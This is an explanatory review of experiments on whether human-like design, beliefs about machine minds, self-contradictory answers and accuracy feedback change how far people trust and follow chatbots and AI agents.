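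People did find the chatbot designed to be most human-like more human-like than the one designed to be least so, by 0.39 on a five-point scale. They also sent it more messages, an increase of a quarter of a standard deviation. But they sent it almost exactly the same number of points, differing by 0.002 standard deviations. The sample was large enough for Schimmelpfennig and colleagues to rule out any average difference bigger than 0.2 standard deviations. Self-reported trust did not rise significantly either.

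This is good evidence that making a chatbot more pleasant to talk to doesn't necessarily make people trust it more. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of believing that a machine has a mind, because the human-like versions did not significantly change how conscious, intelligent or competent people thought the chatbot was, even though people noticed that it behaved more like a person. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that trust stayed the same because perceived competence did. That explanation fits Colombatto's result for intelligence, but this experiment can't test it because perceived competence didn't change.

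Sending points to a chatbot is also different from taking its advice. The traveller who asks about a visa wants to know whether the chatbot's answer is right, while the player in the trust game has to guess whether the chatbot will be generous. The experimenters told players that the chatbot was motivated to maximise its own points, so a player who fully believed this should have sent nothing, however clever or warm the chatbot seemed. A human-like manner might even both raise and lower trust, since a machine that seems more like a person may seem both kinder and more capable of greed.

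Another problem with the human-like design is that it was deliberately less regular. Its varying answer speeds and lengths could have made the chatbot seem less dependable, cancelling out any trust gained from its friendly name. The sociable chatbot with the machine-like design was meant to keep speed and tone uniform, and people sent it no more points than the control version. Irregular timing therefore probably didn't cancel out a large effect of warmth, but it could have cancelled out an effect of the name and emoji. Regularity of speed and style differs from the steadiness that mattered for the flight simulator, since the chatbot's accuracy was never at issue.

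The results differed between countries. In Brazil, people who used the human-like versions reported more trust and more interest in using the chatbot again. In Japan, the version with a human-like design but no added sociability lowered both. The paper's title and abstract emphasise these differences, but I would give them less weight. Each country had only about 100 people per version, enough to detect an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations but not much less. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues compared three versions with the control on six outcomes in six countries. That makes 108 comparisons, and about five would be significant by chance if the versions had no effect. They describe the country results as exploratory. They wrote an analysis plan in advance but never registered it because of an upload problem.

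### Competence, warmth and a voice

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, did vary competence. They recruited 115 people, mostly of student age, and gave a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0 different instructions from one exchange to the next. For 58 participants, the instructions set the chatbot's warmth and competence independently, each at a minimal, moderate or maximal level. Participants rated each combination on seven-point scales.

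Going from minimal to maximal competence raised trust by 2.3 points but had no significant effect on how human-like the chatbot seemed. The same change in warmth raised trust by 0.6 points and human-likeness by 1.3. So what made the chatbot seem like a person was mostly different from what made people trust it.

Most of the effect of competence, about 2.0 of the 2.3 points, came from the step between minimal and moderate competence. This suggests people were reacting mainly to conspicuously poor answers, as the behavioural explanation predicts. Participants could see the chatbot's competence in its replies, so the result can't show that believing the chatbot was intelligent would raise trust if its answers stayed the same.

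The other 57 participants used a chatbot that varied in two kinds of empathy. Cognitive empathy means working out what someone feels, and affective empathy means sharing the feeling. Both made the chatbot seem more human-like, but only cognitive empathy raised trust, by about half a point. This seems to match Colombatto's division between intelligence and experience, with trust depending on understanding feelings rather than sharing them. But people also rated the chatbot with more cognitive empathy as more competent, so they may have trusted it more because it gave better replies.

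Kadambi and colleagues also assigned people to different topics, from biology to relationship advice. People rated the chatbot as more human-like when the topic was personal, but they didn't trust it significantly more or less. This is only weak evidence about the suggestion that feelings might matter more in personal advice, because the groups were small and the experiment measured ratings, not whether anyone took the advice.

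Adding a voice is a simpler change, because the words can stay the same. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) showed 2,165 Americans scripted answers from what looked like a chatbot. Participants clicked to ask 20 ready-made questions, such as whether it was safe to take Topamax with Tylenol. Some only read the answers, and others also heard a synthetic female voice read them aloud. Independently of the voice, the answers began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

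The voice made the system seem slightly more human-like, by less than one point on a 25-point scale, and people rated the same answers as more accurate when they heard them. The voice didn't change how trustworthy they found the system overall, or whether they said they would check the answers elsewhere. Saying "I" had no overall effect on any of these measures, but it raised accuracy ratings for answers about medication and lowered them for answers about careers. Nobody seems to have predicted this pattern, and it needs replicating before anyone relies on it.

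The experiment also shows that a correlation can mislead. People who found the system more human-like rated it as much more trustworthy, but the voice made the system seem more human-like without changing how trustworthy people found it overall. One reason may be that the human-likeness score included a rating of competence, so part of the correlation was between competence and trust.

*Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed data from 1,485 of the same people. The voice raised ratings of competence and human-likeness but had no detectable effect on how conscious the system seemed. A voice can evidently make an answer seem more accurate without making the system seem more conscious, which is a reason to interpret the findings about the car called Iris cautiously.

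Gen Z participants, aged 18 to 26, gave the system the lowest ratings for human-likeness, trustworthiness and accuracy. Baby Boomers, aged 58 to 77, found it more human-like than average but its answers less accurate. *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), an abstract of the same research, reports that Baby Boomers were more likely to say they would verify answers about medication and health, while Gen Z were more likely to say so about cooking. So the group that trusted the system least was not the most likely to say it would check answers where a mistake could do most harm. These are stated intentions, and people may check less than they say.

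These experiments were all short, but *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (2026) describes a longer one, in which 52 people chatted with a friend-like AI for five days and also spent time keeping a journal as a comparison. After the chats, they rated technology as considerably more empathetic (68 against 52), but their trust in chatbots was almost the same (3.30 against 3.25). This result is relevant despite the small sample, because seeing empathy in a machine is closer to seeing a mind in it than calling it human-like is.

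### Do survey answers express beliefs?

All of this research assumes that people who rate a chatbot as conscious believe it is. Colombatto and Fleming had earlier surveyed 300 Americans, and the University of Waterloo reported the results in a news item titled *Is AI conscious?*, with the subtitle "Most people say yes". A third of respondents chose the lowest point on the scale, and the average rating was about 26 out of 100. "Yes" included everyone who thought there was some possibility that the chatbot was conscious, even those whose rating was just above the lowest point.

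Even a high rating may not express a belief. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, lists ten attitudes someone might have when saying "ChatGPT is conscious". Someone filling in a survey might agree with the sentence because that seems to be the expected answer, which Peters calls conformist affirmation. A member of an online forum for Replika fans might say it to show loyalty to the group. Another user might say it the way people talk about cartoon characters, because it makes the conversation more fun. Companies can also benefit from the idea without believing it. Peters notes that Replika's owners advertise an "empathetic friend" but state on a help page that it is not sentient.

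Other attitudes influence a person's thoughts and actions more. As a precaution, she might treat the chatbot as conscious without judging that it is. She might sincerely say that it is conscious while her quick reactions suggest otherwise, which Peters calls an in-between belief. She might fully believe it, whether or not she would give up the belief when shown good evidence against it. Finally, she might have a delusion that it is conscious.

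A person's rating of a chatbot's consciousness should predict whether she takes its advice only if she uses the idea that it is conscious when she reasons and makes decisions. Someone who is playing along or being polite to the experimenter doesn't, and including such people could hide a real effect. Suppose that believers follow a chatbot's advice 70% of the time and everyone else follows it 58% of the time, but only one in five of the people who call it conscious believe it. The people who call it conscious would then follow its advice 60.4% of the time. That is 2.4 points more than everyone else, a difference that would be almost impossible to detect in a study of 410 people.

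Insincere answers can shrink a positive effect in this way, but they can't by themselves make it negative, and Colombatto and colleagues found a slightly negative correlation. Their participants' answers can't all have been meaningless, because ratings of intelligence predicted what people did. A null result for consciousness doesn't show that the consciousness ratings were insincere, because even someone certain that ChatGPT has experiences has no obvious reason to think that this helps it compare populations.

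The survey that Schimmelpfennig and colleagues ran before their experiment seems to support the sceptical view. After a short chat, 75% of 1,100 people in ten countries rated the chatbot as conscious. But when asked to explain in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. Participants instead described the flow of the conversation, whether the chatbot understood their point of view and how fast it replied. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that the rating questions may prompt people to endorse traits such as consciousness.

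That may be right, but the contrast is weaker evidence than it seems. People can't observe consciousness, so someone who believed the chatbot was conscious would still point to the conversation as the reason. Someone asked why a stranger on the phone seemed human is similarly unlikely to answer that he was conscious. The 0.5% figure also depends on how an AI model sorted the answers, and its sorting only moderately matched that of human readers, who often disagreed with each other.

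In Colombatto's study, 43% of people chose the lowest possible consciousness rating, while most of Schimmelpfennig's participants chose one of the two highest of five. The countries differed, and so did the task, since one group had just had a friendly chat, but the wording of the question may matter more. "Conscious" can also mean alert and responsive, which describes a chatbot that remembers what someone said about dinner. Colombatto's study asked specifically about conscious experiences, which leaves less room for that reading. The empathy ratings in *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* may be similarly ambiguous, because a person can call a chatbot empathetic when she means only that it responds well to her moods.

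Peters points out that studies of consciousness attributions to AI have relied entirely on what people say. One alternative is to measure how quickly people link chatbots with words such as "aware" or "unaware". Another is to present evidence against chatbot consciousness and see who changes their answer, since people who answered out of conformity, in play or from firm belief should respond differently.

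Researchers who study robots have tried to measure indirectly whether people perceive a mind in a machine. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) cites work that used a version of the Sally-Anne test, in which one character moves an object while another is away and the participant says where the absent character will look for it. The answer depends on what that character believes. Results from such tests, and people's predictions of how the machine would behave, mostly failed to match their explicit ratings of its mind. This matters for reliance because a user deciding whether to trust a chatbot's answer is also predicting how it will behave. Her expectations of its behaviour may guide her choice better than her survey rating of whether it is conscious.

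## What happens when beliefs and consistency are varied in one experiment?

Most of the experiments so far varied either how well a system performed or how human-like it seemed. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues varied both what people had just heard about language models and whether the answers they then read contradicted themselves. They borrowed the task from an earlier experiment in which contradictions seemed to stop some people from accepting wrong answers.

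### Contradictions that nobody planted

That earlier work, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), began with a small study in which 16 people each answered three questions with ChatGPT's help while thinking aloud. Participants ended up agreeing with ChatGPT in 33 of the 34 cases where its first answer was right and in nine of the 13 where it was wrong. Those who rejected its wrong answers had often checked a source. Contradictions also made people suspicious, for example when ChatGPT wrote that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo and also that each city had hosted twice.

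Kim and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment with 308 Americans. Each person answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water. Each question came with a written answer from "Theta", a fictitious language model that was right half the time. Some answers included an explanation, some links to sources, some both, and some neither. Participants never learned whether Theta had been right. The table gives the share of Theta's answers they agreed with.

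| Theta's answer | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| Wrong | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources shown without an explanation were more useful, because they raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people who did click gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who didn't. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

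People agreed with bare wrong answers more often than with bare right ones, probably because of the choice of questions. Kim and colleagues used only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so participants' own hunches tended to favour the wrong answer.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, while none of the explanations for right answers did. Participants agreed with 83% of the wrong answers that had a coherent explanation and 70% of those that had a contradictory one. This suggests that people notice contradictions and act on them. But the contradictions arose by chance, and the three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways. One was about whether the platypus is the only mammal that doesn't give birth to live young, and anyone who had heard of echidnas could have rejected Theta's answer without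 noticing that it contradicted itself.

### Three videos about language models

Before studying reliance, Chen and colleagues tested whether they could change what people believe about language models. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 Americans with little knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos or none. The videos were each under five minutes long and had the same narrator, the same introduction and similar graphics, but their messages corresponded to Dennett's three stances. The "machine" video explained how a language model repeatedly predicts the next word, the "tool" video gave examples of uses and tips for writing requests, and the "companion" video compared talking to a model with talking to a close friend who cares about you.

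Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities. People who had watched the companion video gave higher ratings than everyone else. They averaged 5.00 for cognitive capacities such as remembering and reasoning (4.47 in the other groups) and 2.15 for emotional capacities (1.62 in the other groups). The machine and tool videos didn't measurably change these ratings.

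Some viewers may have been repeating what they had heard. The companion video ended by calling language models "social and intelligent beings", and viewers were told to base their ratings partly on what they had just learned. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the five capacities mentioned in the video, and the difference remained. That rules out repetition, but viewers who had just heard that a chatbot cares about them could easily have guessed which ratings the experimenters expected for the other capacities.

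Companion viewers saw more of a mind in language models than tool viewers did, but they didn't trust the models' output more. They rated their trust at 4.31 out of 7, and tool viewers rated theirs at 4.77. This shows that a message can raise belief in a machine's mind without raising trust. The lower rating isn't evidence that such belief reduces trust, because the tool video also described many practical uses and explained how to get better results.

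### Contradictory answers from Theta

In August 2025 Chen and colleagues recruited another 604 people, again randomly assigned them to one of the videos or none, and gave them eight questions to answer with Theta's help. This time every answer from Theta had an explanation and none had sources. Correctness and coherence varied independently, so each participant saw two answers that were right and coherent, two right but self-contradictory, two wrong but coherent, and two wrong and self-contradictory. GPT-4o wrote most of the contradictory answers, with instructions to put the contradiction somewhere in the middle, where a careful reader would probably catch it and someone skimming would not.

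Participants agreed with 85% of the coherent answers and 62% of the contradictory ones. They also spent longer on questions with contradictory answers (77 seconds on average versus 57) and wrote follow-up questions for Theta more often (43% versus 22%). So contradictions seem to have made people more vigilant as well as less reliant. Because the same question could come with any of the four kinds of answer, differences between questions can't explain this result, as they might in the earlier experiment.

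Whether Theta was right had no reliable effect on agreement. People agreed with it more when it was wrong (80%) than when it was right (71%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). The questions came from the earlier experiment, so misleading hunches could again be the reason. The answer key is also debatable in places, since the questions were originally taken from children's trivia books. According to the key, our eyes have more than a million moving parts, but even the coherent explanation for that answer includes the caveat that many of these may not be moving parts as such.

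The videos made little difference to overall agreement, which was 74% with the tool video, 75% with the machine video, 76% with no video and 77% with the companion video. These differences were not statistically significant.

The machine video did, however, lower agreement with contradictory answers. Its viewers agreed with 57% of them, compared with roughly 64% in the other groups. They agreed with 87% of the coherent answers, about the same as everyone else. Viewers seem to have noticed more contradictions or taken them more seriously. If they had become readier to object in general, they should have rejected more coherent answers too.

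The machine video hadn't lowered ratings of mental capacities, so this result probably doesn't show that people are more careful with a system when they don't see a mind in it. The video did explain how a model produces text, one probable word after another, which Lee and See would call process information. Viewers who think of an answer as the work of an author who knows the subject may dismiss a contradiction as a slip, while those who have just learned about next-word prediction have less reason to assume that there was a correct thought behind it. Chen and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

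### Did using Theta change what people believed?

Participants rated ten of the mental capacities before or after answering the questions, with the order chosen at random. Among people who had watched the companion video, those who had already used Theta rated language models' cognitive capacities at 5.4, compared with 5.8 for those who hadn't used it yet. Among those who had watched the tool video, the ratings were 4.8 and 5.3. Ratings of emotional capacities did not fall. The evidence is fairly weak, because the drop in cognitive ratings was not significant when Chen and colleagues analysed the groups together. But it makes sense that people would think less of a model's reasoning after seeing it contradict itself four times in eight answers.

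This seems to conflict with the experiments on robotic gadgets, in which people saw slightly more of a mind in machines that behaved unpredictably. But the ratings in those experiments also covered free will and emotions, whereas Theta's answers affected ratings of capacities such as knowing and reasoning. An unpredictable machine, such as an alarm clock that jumps on its owner, may seem to have a will of its own without seeming clever.

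In an exploratory analysis, people who attributed more cognitive capacities to language models agreed with Theta more often, while emotional attributions did not predict agreement. This partly matches what Colombatto and colleagues found for ChatGPT's advice. But the drop in ratings makes the correlation harder to interpret. If using Theta changes people's beliefs, participants who noticed more contradictions would have agreed with it less and also thought less of language models afterwards. That would produce the correlation even if nobody's beliefs had affected their answers. The ratings also concerned language models in general, and someone could think highly of them while doubting an unfamiliar one called Theta.

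### Does behaviour beat belief?

A contradiction lowered agreement by 23 percentage points, while a video that made people see more of a mind in language models barely changed it. But the contradiction was a much stronger intervention than the video, so the comparison is only limited evidence that people respond to how a system behaves and not to what they believe about its mind. The contradiction was on the screen while participants were deciding and concerned the question they had to answer, whereas the video came earlier and was about language models in general.

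The exploratory analysis gives a rough estimate of how much the companion video could have affected agreement with Theta. People who rated Theta's cognitive capacities one point higher on the seven-point scale agreed with it about three percentage points more often, and the companion video raised those ratings by about half a point. Even if the whole correlation came from beliefs influencing agreement, the video would be expected to raise agreement by only about 1.5 percentage points. Companion viewers agreed with Theta 0.8 percentage points more often than people who had watched no video. Each group's average had a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, so the experiment could not distinguish an effect of 1.5 percentage points from no effect.

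The same estimate implies that moving someone from the bottom of the cognitive scale to the top would change agreement by about 18 points, less than a single contradiction did. This assumes that the correlation reflects the true effect of belief, but imprecise ratings could make that effect look too small, and the influence of behaviour on belief could make it look too large. Still, on the available evidence, contradictions were the stronger influence in this task, and a null result for the videos was to be expected whether or not beliefs matter.

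The companion video also raised attributions of both intelligence and emotion. If these affect reliance in opposite directions, as the correlations for ChatGPT's advice suggest, the two changes could have cancelled each other out. A better video would raise only one of them.

Half of Theta's answers contradicted themselves, far more than people would meet in ordinary use. Someone who has caught two contradictions in the first four answers will probably look for more, and her opinion of language models may matter less once she has such an easy test. If only one answer in 50 contradicted itself, she would usually have only the fluency of the text and her existing opinion of the system to go on, so beliefs might have more influence. A rare contradiction would also be easier to miss, so the difference between viewers of the machine video and everyone else could grow or disappear.

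The participants and the task also limit what can be concluded. Chen and colleagues excluded anyone who used language models more than twice a week, so the results apply to people with little experience of their own to weigh against a video. The answers had no consequences for participants, and the session usually took less than 20 minutes. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes a set-up closer to real work, in which people completed three timed tasks with a chatbot and a search engine side by side while the experimenters planted plausible false statements in the chatbot's responses. Showing the three videos before tasks like those would better test whether the videos affect reliance.

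Another difficulty is that Theta's behaviour varied in both consistency and accuracy. Its contradictions affected people strongly, but its accuracy had no reliable effect. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested accuracy more thoroughly. In one experiment, 203 students each had five conversations with a language model that argued for an answer to a science or reasoning question. In the first four, the model was always right for some students and always wrong for others. In the fifth, it argued for a wrong answer to a question the student had confidently got right.

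When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, the model with the good record persuaded 67% of them in the fifth conversation, and the model with the bad record persuaded 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which was not a significant difference. So a system's record can greatly affect reliance, but only if people can see it. Anyone who read carefully could see Theta's contradictions, but not how accurate it was.

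Accuracy can also matter without feedback if people know something about the subject. During the first four conversations, students without feedback came to agree with the model 81% of the time when it was right and they had been wrong, but only 48% of the time when it was wrong and they had been right. The students had felt confident about these questions. In two earlier experiments, Jones and colleagues had found no such advantage for correct answers in a final conversation about a question the student was unsure of. Theta's questions were chosen to be beyond most people's knowledge, so the results for Theta don't show that people are generally unable to tell right answers from wrong ones.

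Jones and colleagues also compared participants who had the same kind of adviser but held different beliefs about it. In their last experiment, some participants unknowingly exchanged messages with another person, and 53% of them thought the adviser was an AI. The advisers persuaded 51% of participants in one belief group and 47% in the other. Thinking an adviser is human surely involves attributing a full set of mental capacities to it, so this difference in belief is much bigger than the one the companion video produced. But only 123 people had a human adviser, too few to rule out a difference in persuasion of ten percentage points or more. Participants also formed these beliefs themselves, perhaps partly from how well the adviser argued.

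### Why a coherent answer can be wrong

Participants agreed with 85% of Theta's coherent answers, although half of those answers were wrong. The four versions of the answer about lungs and skin, where the correct answer is the lungs, show how this can happen.

| Kind of answer | Theta's answer | Figures in the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right and coherent | Lungs | Lungs 80–85% water, skin about 64% |
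| Right and contradictory | Lungs | Skin about 70%, lungs 30%, then lungs about 80% |
| Wrong and coherent | Skin | Lungs around 10%, skin close to 90% |
| Wrong and contradictory | Skin | Skin about 64%, lungs about 83% |

The wrong answer that contradicts itself is much more useful than the wrong answer that is coherent. Its figures are nearly the same as those in the correct, coherent answer, so a reader who compares the two percentages can work out that the lungs contain more water. A reader can't do this with the coherent wrong answer, because its figures are also wrong and support its wrong conclusion.

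Leaving facts out can have the same effect. One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The contradictory wrong answer was yes, but it gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which makes the share roughly half. The coherent wrong answer gave a figure for Brazil and stressed how much smaller its neighbours were, but never mentioned the continent's total. This left readers with nothing to check the claim against, so the error was harder to detect in the vaguer answer.

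A reader who accepted every coherent answer and chose the opposite whenever Theta contradicted itself would be right on the first and last rows of the table and wrong on the middle two. Since the four kinds of answer were equally common, she would score 50%, the same as if she always agreed with Theta or tossed a coin. Participants did slightly worse, scoring about 45% whether Theta's answer was coherent or not. The extra care that contradictions prompted didn't make them more accurate, and the machine video's viewers had little to gain from rejecting more of the contradictory answers, since half of those were right.

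Chen and colleagues planted contradictions equally often in right and wrong answers. In practice, wrong answers may contradict themselves more often, as they did in the earlier experiment. Of the 24 explanations that Kim and colleagues collected, 12 supported wrong answers. Three explanations contradicted themselves, and all three supported wrong answers, so a reader would have been right to reject them. But nine of the 21 coherent explanations also supported wrong answers, so finding an explanation coherent would have lowered the chance that its answer was wrong only from 50% to 43%.

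The improvement is smaller for a better system. Suppose a chatbot gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong, and again a quarter of the wrong answers and none of the right ones contradict themselves. Of the 975 coherent answers, 75 are wrong, an error rate of 7.7% compared with 10% overall. These figures may also overstate how useful coherence is as a test, because Kim and colleagues got the wrong explanations by asking ChatGPT why a false answer was correct. A model that has to defend a false answer may include true facts that undermine it. When a model makes a mistake unprompted, its supporting details may fit the mistake better.

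People seem to give a coherent explanation more weight than this. In the earlier experiment, participants agreed with 83% of wrong answers that had a coherent explanation, compared with 73% of those with no explanation and 70% of those with a contradictory one, so a contradictory explanation was about as persuasive as none.

A careful user might ask the same question again to see whether the answer changes. This tests run-to-run consistency and has a similar weakness. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that language models had answered wrongly and had each model answer them another 15 times. Sometimes all 16 answers had the same wrong meaning. In the two model families they compared, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts than smaller models did, but about as many, or slightly more, that stayed the same. A standard method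 that detects errors by comparing repeated answers did about as well as guessing on these stable errors.

But different models often made different mistakes. A larger model from another company consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions to which one mid-sized model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer. A user who doubts a fluent, coherent answer and has no source to check may therefore learn more by asking a different model than by asking the same one again.

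## Which findings about automation hold for chatbots and AI agents?

The gauge monitor in the flight simulator did one job, and its users could look at the gauges themselves. Chatbots differ from it in ways that could make some older findings apply more strongly and others less. So do AI agents, which use a language model to take actions such as editing files or issuing refunds. The table compares the features that matter most for reliance and checking.

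| Feature | Gauge monitor | Chatbot or AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Range of work | Watches four engine gauges | Takes on almost anything the user can describe |
| Failure rate | One figure, which the experimenters chose | Changes with the topic and the wording |
| Evidence of a failure | A pointer out of position | Often nothing visible in the answer |
| Behaviour over time | The same program throughout | Varies between runs and changes with each new model |

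Operators in the pasteuriser experiments who lost trust in one function of a pump also lost trust in its other function, but not in independent equipment. Users see a chatbot as one piece of equipment, whatever they ask it. If the finding carries over, a bad recipe from a chatbot will make users doubt its advice on visas, and a run of good recipes will make them trust that advice more than they should. The experiments can't show how far trust or distrust would spread across a chatbot's many uses, because the pump had only two functions.

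An operator who paid attention to the gauge monitor could learn roughly how often it failed. Aviation regulators set a target in advance, which Rabanser and colleagues cite as one catastrophic error per billion flight hours for the US Federal Aviation Administration. A chatbot has no comparable figure, because its error rate depends on what people ask. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that even the ranking of AI agents varies with the sample of tasks, their difficulty and the judge. This weakens the finding that trust follows a system's record when it is applied to chatbots. Users may still respond to the answers they have seen, but those answers may not reliably predict whether the next one will be correct.

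Chatbots have no alarms, and the computer in the 1993 experiment gave none when it missed a fault; its green "OK" light stayed on. But errors are harder to see in a chatbot's answer. A drifting pointer is plainly out of place, whereas a false visa rule reads just like a true one. The findings about complacency should therefore apply even more strongly to chatbots, because a user who stops checking gets even less evidence that she should start again. However, the pointer returned to normal after ten seconds, while a chatbot's answer stays on the screen, so lack of time should explain fewer of the errors that chatbot users miss.

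People in the 1993 experiment missed failures only when they had other work to do. Someone reading a chatbot's answer may have nothing else to attend to, so the effect could be weaker. AI agents recreate the experiment's conditions because they can work for minutes or hours while the user does something else. One student interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked in the background.

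When a company replaces the model behind a chatbot, the user's experience with the old model becomes a less reliable guide to the chatbot's accuracy. Strickland's students faced similar sudden changes, and their estimates of accuracy lagged even though they learned the truth about every ship. Chatbot users learn the truth about far fewer answers, so their estimates should lag further.

### Why is a chatbot's record hard to learn?

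Suppose a chatbot is right about visas 80% of the time. A traveller who checks five of its visa answers has a 33% chance of finding no mistakes (0.8⁵). If her checks reveal only half of its mistakes, that chance rises to 59%, and she would have to check 29 answers to be 95% sure of finding at least one. Even if it has also given her hundreds of good answers about cooking, she can infer little from them about its accuracy on visas.

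Users have to generalise from the answers they have seen. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) collected examples of how people generalise from a model's answer to a single question, and found that they did so in predictable ways that didn't match the models' abilities. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them.

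A stronger model can produce worse results than a weak one if its users can't tell which questions to answer themselves. Suppose a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses ten. The weak model makes obvious mistakes, so its users give it only the 20 easiest questions out of 100. It gets them all right and scores 20. The stronger model answers a few hard questions impressively, so its users give it all 100. It gets 90 right and 10 wrong, for a score of −10.

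Those experiments used models from 2024, and current ones make fewer mistakes. Higher accuracy helps, but it doesn't remove the problem if people expect the remaining mistakes in the wrong places. For example, users may not expect rewording a request to matter, because a customer-service worker who understands "cancel my subscription" will also understand "end my plan". But when Rabanser and colleagues gave AI agents five paraphrases of each instruction, some models did noticeably worse, especially on open-ended tasks. Most of the same models coped well with technical faults, such as a tool that returned an error. A user who expects an agent to have a person's strengths and weaknesses would probably predict the opposite.

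Beliefs about a machine's mind may therefore matter more for a chatbot than for a pump. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* argues that talking to a machine encourages people to reason about it as they would about a person, and that a few natural-sounding replies can be enough for them to form a belief about how it works. The traveller might assume that a chatbot that explains visa rules so clearly must understand them as an immigration officer would, which is a belief about its intelligence rather than its feelings.

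Explanations strengthen the effect. In an experiment by Rebholz and colleagues, described in In-Mind, people made numerical estimates after seeing ChatGPT's advice. They gave the advice more weight if it came with an explanation or if they could ask for one. They also gave it more weight than their own first estimate, whereas people in the older experiments that Bailey and colleagues pooled moved less than halfway towards advice. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough. Participants discounted advice when the explanation suggested it was poor, but wrong answers can also come with persuasive explanations, as Theta's did.

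Users' reactions to finding a mistake vary widely. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about plausible but false answers from chatbots. Of the respondents, 49% said such answers had not changed their trust, 20% reported a small decrease and 31% a large one.

Under the delta rule, a mistake lowers trust only as far as it is surprising, so the 49% doesn't necessarily show that many people ignore a chatbot's record. Some respondents said they had been sceptical from the beginning, and others hadn't knowingly received a false answer, so they may have had nothing to react to. The rule also fits some of the large decreases, which came from people who hadn't known that chatbots invent things until the survey showed them an example.

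About one respondent in ten described adjusting trust to the stakes. One said they trusted the information completely when a mistake would be acceptable, but only 70–80% when it had to be right. Adjusting trust this way is correct under the checking formula, although people may describe themselves as more careful than they are.

### Do people follow a chatbot's wrong answers?

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) measured what people did instead of asking them what they do. Their three experiments gave 1,372 people questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is usually wrong. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Some participants worked alone, while others could consult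 a chatbot whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. Wharton Executive Education (2026) describes the wrong answers as confident-sounding.

In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 points when it was wrong. Using it also made people more confident, even when they answered wrongly. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that in an experiment with 359 people, participants followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

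Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that the user adopts the AI's answer without constructing one of her own. The figures don't require such a strong description. Someone who knows that chatbots usually solve such puzzles may sensibly accept an answer without working it out, just as she would accept a calculator's. Her reliance would then be based on chatbots' general record, which the experimenters' hidden instructions would have made a misleading guide in the experiment.

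The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes another experiment designed to exclude this explanation. The researchers used a model that was usually wrong on the questions they asked. People using it got 9% of the questions right, compared with 27% for people working without AI. Following the model was clearly a mistake, but unless participants could tell how poor it was, they may have assumed it was as good as the chatbots they used at home.

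People followed wrong advice less often when they received feedback on their answers and could earn a bonus. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, half of the 450 participants could earn a small bonus and learned immediately whether each answer was correct. This raised the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. The result agrees with the experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which a model's past accuracy mattered only to students who received feedback.

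Shaw and Nave introduced the bonus and the feedback together, so either could have caused the improvement. In the experiment with the usually wrong model, payment raised accuracy only from 9% to 16%. This suggests that feedback caused much of the improvement in Shaw and Nave's experiment, although the two experiments differed in other ways. Even with both the bonus and feedback, people rejected less than half of the wrong advice. Their reliance changed in response to the AI's record, but slowly or incompletely, as estimates of accuracy did in the older experiments.

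Participants were more likely to accept AI's wrong answers if they trusted AI more, enjoyed effortful thinking less, or scored lower on a measure of reasoning ability, none of which is a belief that the chatbot has a mind.

### Are AI agents becoming more predictable?

If agents' failures became easier to foresee, users could rely on agents more and check their work only where it mattered. Rabanser and colleagues studied this by measuring several aspects of reliability separately from accuracy in 15 models released over about two years, up to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and others from 2026. Accuracy rose steadily over that time, but overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability score averages run-to-run consistency, the match between confidence and success, and robustness to changes such as paraphrased instructions. It improved moderately on simulated customer-service tasks and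 hardly at all on open-ended tasks that involved searching the web and working with files.

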